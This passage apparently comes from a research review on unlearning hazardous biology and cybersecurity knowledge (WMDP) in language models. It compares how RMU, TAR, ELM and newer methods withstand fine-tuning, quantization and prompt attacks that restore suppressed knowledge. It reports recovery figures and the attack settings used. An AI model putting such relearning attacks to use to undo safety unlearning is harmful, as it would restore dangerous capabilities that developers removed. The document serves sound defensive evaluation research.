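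The two studies disagree about which fine-tuning test best predicts vulnerability to prompts. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to an automated prompt search correlated more strongly with resistance to fine-tuning on the topic than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found that vulnerability to prompts most closely matched vulnerability to mild changes to the model, including fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Che's study covered more models, but both studies relied on a single base model, and they used different prompt attacks. A developer would do better to run both kinds of fine-tuning test than to trust either correlation. In Fan and colleagues' prompt tests, ELM showed almost no resistance.

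Another test used *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. Many people who download open models do this routinely. Quantization doesn't seem to restore WMDP knowledge. Storing RMU's weights in 4 bits left its WMDP score at 26% and lowered MMLU from 60% to 56%, while NPO's scores did not change. On a different task, removing the text of books, quantization brought back much of what NPO had removed.

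### Results from 2026

Newer studies confirm that fine-tuning reverses RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave every model it attacked the same amount of fine-tuning. Zephyr-7B with RMU recovered the most, rising 27.8 points from a score near guessing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* fine-tuned models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others. RMU's score rose from 26.7% to 49.8% on biology and from 28.7% to 54.6% on cybersecurity.

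The evidence on fine-tuning with unrelated data is less consistent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which brief fine-tuning on unrelated examples undid most of RMU's effect. Fan and colleagues found RMU more resistant to such training than other methods. Both findings could be right, since RMU could lose most of its effect and still be more resistant than the others.

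*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) compared RMU, ELM and TAR by fine-tuning unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and testing them on 255 others. Some of the unlearning methods in the comparison made the fine-tuning attack take more steps, but only at small learning rates. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' conclusion that results for TAR depend heavily on how an attacker runs the training.

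TRIAGE also shows that damage to a model can distort the results in either direction. After gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B answered 26.3% of general questions correctly, which is close to guessing. Fine-tuning raised that to 54.5% and also raised accuracy on the removed topic by 16.5 points. The fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model, so the gain on the removed topic doesn't show that it specifically restored the unwanted knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B, three similarly damaged models stayed broken and regained at most 1.2 points, which would look like excellent resistance if their general ability weren't checked. Testers therefore need to measure general ability both before and after the attack.

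*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SafeTuneBed, searches for the attack settings that make a model most harmful, but counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The benchmark tests whether models still refuse harmful requests, not whether they have lost knowledge, and it doesn't include RMU or ELM.

It does include a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the worst result over nine attacks was 0.76 for TAR and 0.88 for the undefended model. But before any attack, TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves on three models, it lowered average harmfulness slightly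 on one, from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on the other two.

Researchers are looking for ways to get TAR's resistance with less computation. One is *sharpness-aware minimization*, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. The survey reports that NPO with this addition matched TAR's robustness using far less computation. The combined method would still have to overcome NPO's damage to general ability.

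Other methods build on RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that restricting the forget loss to the directions in which activations vary least hardly helped by itself, reducing the biology recovery from 23.1 points to 20.7. Adding a technique that protects activations not specific to the topic reduced the recovery to 7.3 points, but this version had forgotten less to begin with, scoring 32.2% before the attack. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second training stage after RMU and reports less recovery from both harmful and harmless fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B. The model also became better at learning a new task, sorting news articles by subject, which suggests that the defence does not work by making the model hard to train.

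## Experiments on whether knowledge is deleted or hidden

Researchers can't tell from the recovered share whether fine-tuning an unlearned model uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. To separate the two cases, they can fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from those. They can also give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the material and check whether its score rises as much.

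### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The founding year of the World Health Organization is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949 instead, and the model had learned that year in training. If an unlearning method really removes the fact, the unlearned weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the chance variation of training. In symbols:

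**I(U(θ); Y) = 0**

Here θ denotes the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer. I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of facts, split it into two groups, T and V, then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. Learning the facts in T doesn't help the model work out those in V, so if it can answer the V questions again, the answers must still have been in the weights.

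They built four datasets for this:

- *Years* asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- *MMLU* sorts the benchmark's subjects into ten categories with little overlap. Four serve for fine-tuning, one for testing and five as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. The full benchmark was unsuitable because some of its questions rely on the same fact.
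- *Random Birthdays* pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, Gradient Difference, and a simple method that trains the model on wrong answers. Each run used 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing, and most runs used Llama-3-8B. They chose settings under which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain questions. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to fine-tune and test the model, since a model that has lost a fact should fail in any format.

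They report a recovery rate, which differs from the recovered share:

**recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning ÷ original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning**

On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge fine-tuning recovered. For example, if the original model scores 65% and fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score from 30% to 57.2%, the recovery rate is 88%, but fine-tuning has restored 78% of the lost accuracy. A model that only guesses would still have a recovery rate of 38% in this example. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

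Deeb and Roger also tested the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues released, and fine-tuning restored most of its lost accuracy too, so poor tuning of RMU doesn't explain the result. The need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain it either. On the Years dataset, they strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates.

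The design depends on T revealing nothing about V. To check this on Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, about six points above guessing, and that gap may come from picking the best of many runs.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught a model the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the first half had to store them. Then they froze the first half and applied Gradient Difference to the second. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while the model still answered 82% of the questions about other people's birthdays correctly. Fine-tuning on T raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

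In the main experiment on Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Facts that a model has just learned by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from its original training. The evidence comes from one dataset, and an earlier version, which accidentally contained duplicate names, gave the opposite result. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about other studies that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, such as those by Skow and colleagues and Shkabrii and colleagues.

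A low score on V would not prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, fine-tuning on T would uncover only the facts in T. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers because these were small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. In one experiment they applied unlearning to 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class.

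A classifier that has never seen these pictures still labels about half of them correctly, from what it has learned about other aeroplanes. The right target for accuracy after unlearning is therefore 50%, and many methods came close to it. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The classifier they had retrained from scratch stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

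The comparison rules out the possibility that the extra training had only made the models better at recognising aeroplanes in general. It works only for unusual pictures, because a classifier can label a typical aeroplane picture correctly even if it wasn't trained on that picture, which leaves almost nothing to unlearn or recover.

For language models, the equivalent is to filter out the unwanted text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) judged unlearning against filtered models small enough to train from scratch.

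Lee and colleagues' first pair of models had 100 million weights each. One was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other on only the English. The researchers then trained the bilingual model, on text in both languages, to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities. The two ended up agreeing almost perfectly, which would be ideal unlearning if only behaviour mattered.

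They fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, about eight million tokens. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. They found the same pattern in a second pair of models, where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model to imitate the English-only one, this time starting from random weights. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. All three models gave nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, so tests of their ordinary answers could not have revealed that the bilingual model would learn Korean faster. Its advantage must have come from what its earlier training left in the weights.

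### Moving the weights further from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for features of the weights that predict whether forgetting will last. One was the distance between the original and unlearned weights. In a model with only two weights, a change from (1, 2) to (4, 6) would be a distance of 5. The other was whether performance stays good along the straight line between the two sets of weights, for instance at their average. Unlearned models farther from the original resisted fine-tuning better.

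They therefore designed methods that reward distance during unlearning, and these resisted fine-tuning significantly better than methods that work only on outputs or activations. The unlearning phase took 100 passes through the training images, a third as many as the original training. That is practical for 50,000 small images, but would take a very large amount of compute for a language model's training text.

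How far unlearning moves a model's weights can't fully explain how well the model resists recovery of the knowledge. In many networks, a developer could double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next, which would move the weights a long way without changing any output or removing any knowledge. Distance probably predicts resistance because the methods that moved the weights far also damaged the knowledge stored in them. A developer who used distance as a target would still need to test whether the knowledge could be recovered.

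### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

The most drastic change a developer can make is to replace all of the model's weights. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first unlearned a model with RMU, Gradient Difference, or a method that maximises entropy on the forget set. They then distilled the unlearned model into a student of the same size with random starting weights. Suppressed knowledge doesn't reach the teacher's outputs, so the student can't copy it.

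The students relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. On arithmetic, RMU benefited less than the other methods. After unlearning, the RMU teacher answered only 62% of the addition and subtraction questions correctly, and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division questions right. The teacher trained to maximise entropy scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can be no better than its teacher at keeping wanted skills while forgetting unwanted ones.

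Training a student from scratch costs about as much as the original training, but unlike filtering, it doesn't require the developer to label the whole training collection. Unlearning used labels for less than 0.01% of it, and distillation used the rest unlabelled. Developers also distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they plan to do this anyway, unlearning the teacher first adds little cost.

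To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, then repairs the model by distillation from the undamaged version:

**damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number**

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, an unlearned weight of 2.0 and a random number of 1.0 combine to give 0.8 + 0.06, or 0.86. The weight stays the same if α is zero, and the student starts from scratch if α and β are both 1.

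A larger α made forgetting last longer, but the repair took more computation. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The strongest settings matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The amount of random noise mattered much less than α, so shrinking the weights seems to cause most of the effect.

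The results on hazardous knowledge are more modest. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's existing Gemma-2-2B model after using RMU or entropy maximisation to unlearn that knowledge. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion used to train the model originally. The table shows how well general knowledge recovered.

| α | MMLU after distillation (%) |
|---|---|
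| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

The main WMDP experiments therefore used an α of 0.25. UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to several kinds of fine-tuning attack on biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU scores fell by 4.9 points on average, and with that loss counted, the trade-off between lasting forgetting and general knowledge was about the same as with methods that need less compute.

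Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation. In the small experiments, distillation with an α of 0.6 required text equal to 35% of the training collection for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma-2-2B, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, more than 1,300 times what they used. The explanation is plausible, but only a developer with enough computing power for that much distillation could test it. The unwanted skills in the small experiments were also very broad. Korean made up half of one model's training text, whereas hazardous virology is a far smaller part of what a model learns and is harder to separate from the rest.

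### Unlearning in successive layers

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes why fine-tuning on some of the unlearned facts brings back the others. It proposes that unlearning creates a single mechanism, an *inhibitor*, that suppresses the whole forget set, and that fine-tuning on any part of the set switches the inhibitor off, so all the facts return.

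Their remedy is to make the model learn several inhibitors. With three groups of facts, A, B and C, the developer first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The developer then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The first inhibitor can't cover all three groups, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C. If someone later fine-tunes the model on C, the inhibitor from the last stage should fail, but those from the earlier stages should still suppress A.

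A small classifier that sorts points on a plane shows the effect. After ordinary unlearning of two groups, A and B, retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A only to 30%. Retraining on A still raised accuracy on B to 96%, so the protection worked in only one direction.

Qian and colleagues then applied the procedure to RMU on Zephyr-7B, dividing the WMDP questions into three groups. They fine-tuned the models on either the multiple-choice questions or raw text about the same material. The table shows percent accuracy on a group held out from fine-tuning, where lower is better. The last row averages the rows above.

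| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 46.5 |

In the best case for layered unlearning, fine-tuning on questions from C left accuracy on A at 26%, about the level of guessing. But when the attacker had questions from an earlier group and wanted to recover a later one, the layered model did worse than plain RMU in five of six comparisons. With raw text, the layered model's average advantage shrank to less than one point, and its highest score was four points above RMU's. Qian and colleagues present layered unlearning as more robust overall, but their raw-text results hardly support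 that.

The one-way protection might still help a developer who puts the most dangerous material in the first group. An attacker who could find text only on the less dangerous groups would then recover less of that material. But someone with access to the scientific literature would probably have text on all the groups.

Layered unlearning also takes one round of training per group, and each round needs its own settings. The model has to tell every pair of groups apart, and the number of pairs rises from three with three groups to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on unrelated text.

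### Changing the directions that fine-tuning doesn't restore

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which introduces Minor Component Unlearning, looks for the same weakness in the activations. The researchers ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and sorted the directions in its activations by how much the activations varied along them. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the few directions that accounted for most of the variation. Later fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less along the directions with little variation.

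They explain this with a simplified model of training, in which fine-tuning reverses a share of the change that depends on the variance along each direction:

**share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k × variance × number of steps)**

The constant k depends on the training settings. If k times the variance is 0.1, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change in 30 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 30 steps reverse only 3%. The formula alone implies that an attacker could still reverse 95% in 3,000 steps. The researchers argue that this would fail because, along such directions, different training examples push the weights in different ways and their effects largely cancel out. Both arguments assume that training is approximately linear, which isn't true of real networks.

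Minor Component Unlearning removes the high-variance directions from each activation before it computes the forget loss. If an activation is (10, 1) and the first entry varies most, the loss is computed from (0, 1). This adds little computation because the program finds these directions once, before unlearning begins.

This hardly helps RMU alone. Most of the improvement comes from combining it with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters high-variance directions out of each weight update. The combination works best with MLP Breaking, another unlearning method, which makes the output of each feed-forward layer perpendicular to its original output.

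The next table gives scores, in percent, from Deeb and Roger's design, in which a model is fine-tuned on 80% of the questions and tested on the remaining 20%. The recovered shares are calculated from original scores of 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity. The original MMLU score was 65.1%.

| Method | Biology | Recovered share | Cybersecurity | Recovered share | MMLU (biology / cybersecurity version) |
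|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 62% | 28.7 → 54.6 | 90% | 45.5 / 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 → 47.6 | 55% | 28.0 → 50.5 | 76% | 63.7 / 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 32.2 → 39.5 | 23% | 31.7 → 43.3 | 45% | 63.5 / 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 85% | 27.3 → 55.8 | 94% | 58.7 / 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 18% | 20.2 → 37.2 | 45% | 64.8 / 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 22.8 → 26.4 | 9% | 25.9 → 31.6 | 18% | 64.5 / 64.7 |

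In the last row, the biology score after fine-tuning is still about what guessing would give, and the model has lost less than one point on MMLU. The biology version of RMU lost almost 20 points on MMLU, far more than in Li and colleagues' tests, so the method was badly tuned here. Its general knowledge recovered once CIR was added.

Another experiment tested whether the choice of directions matters. On cybersecurity, accuracy after fine-tuning was 31.6% with the 32 main directions removed, 36.9% with 32 from the middle of the ranking removed, and 37.6% with 32 random ones removed. Removing the main directions led to the lowest accuracy, as expected, but the differences are not large for a small set of test questions.

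More seriously, Deeb and Roger warned that their test can miss knowledge when a method hides each fact separately. Minor Component Unlearning avoids the directions that many examples share and changes those specific to individual examples. Layered unlearning tries to replace one shared mechanism with several. Both methods could therefore do well on this test by hiding facts in a more scattered way instead of removing them. Comparing the unlearned models with one that never learned the material would help, as would trying other kinds of attack. The paper on minor components leaves prompt attacks and recovery through quantization to future work.

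### What carries over to TAR and ELM

RMU is the only one of the three methods that researchers have tested in most of these experiments on language models, so much about TAR and ELM has to be inferred.

Lee and colleagues tried to include TAR but found no settings that preserved enough general ability in the time they spent. They expect TAR would have failed against some attacks. Siddiqui and colleagues used a version of TAR as a baseline, but they tested it on small image classifiers, which are a poor guide to how a language model stores biology. The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who recovered most of a TAR model's biology knowledge by fine-tuning it on its retain set. This resembles the experiment with aeroplanes, but it had no model trained on filtered data for comparison.

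TAR also seems a poor candidate for distillation. A student model copies its teacher's outputs, so it would reproduce the bad writing that Che and colleagues found in TAR models.

None of these experiments included ELM. Jang and colleagues have already shown, using filler text, that ELM leaves knowledge in the weights, and the results from the English and Korean models suggest that a better description of the novice would not change this. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched a real novice almost perfectly but still relearned Korean quickly. ELM also changes only four layers, through narrow adapters, so most of the weights stay the same. If the distance the weights move matters in language models as it does in image classifiers, ELM's forgetting should be easy to reverse, and Che and colleagues found that it was.

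An ELM model could be a better teacher for distillation than an RMU model, since it forgets roughly as much and writes more fluently on the removed topic. None of these studies tested this, however, and the filler text experiment showed that an ELM model still gives the right answers in some contexts. If the distillation text included such contexts, the student would learn the knowledge that ELM was meant to remove.
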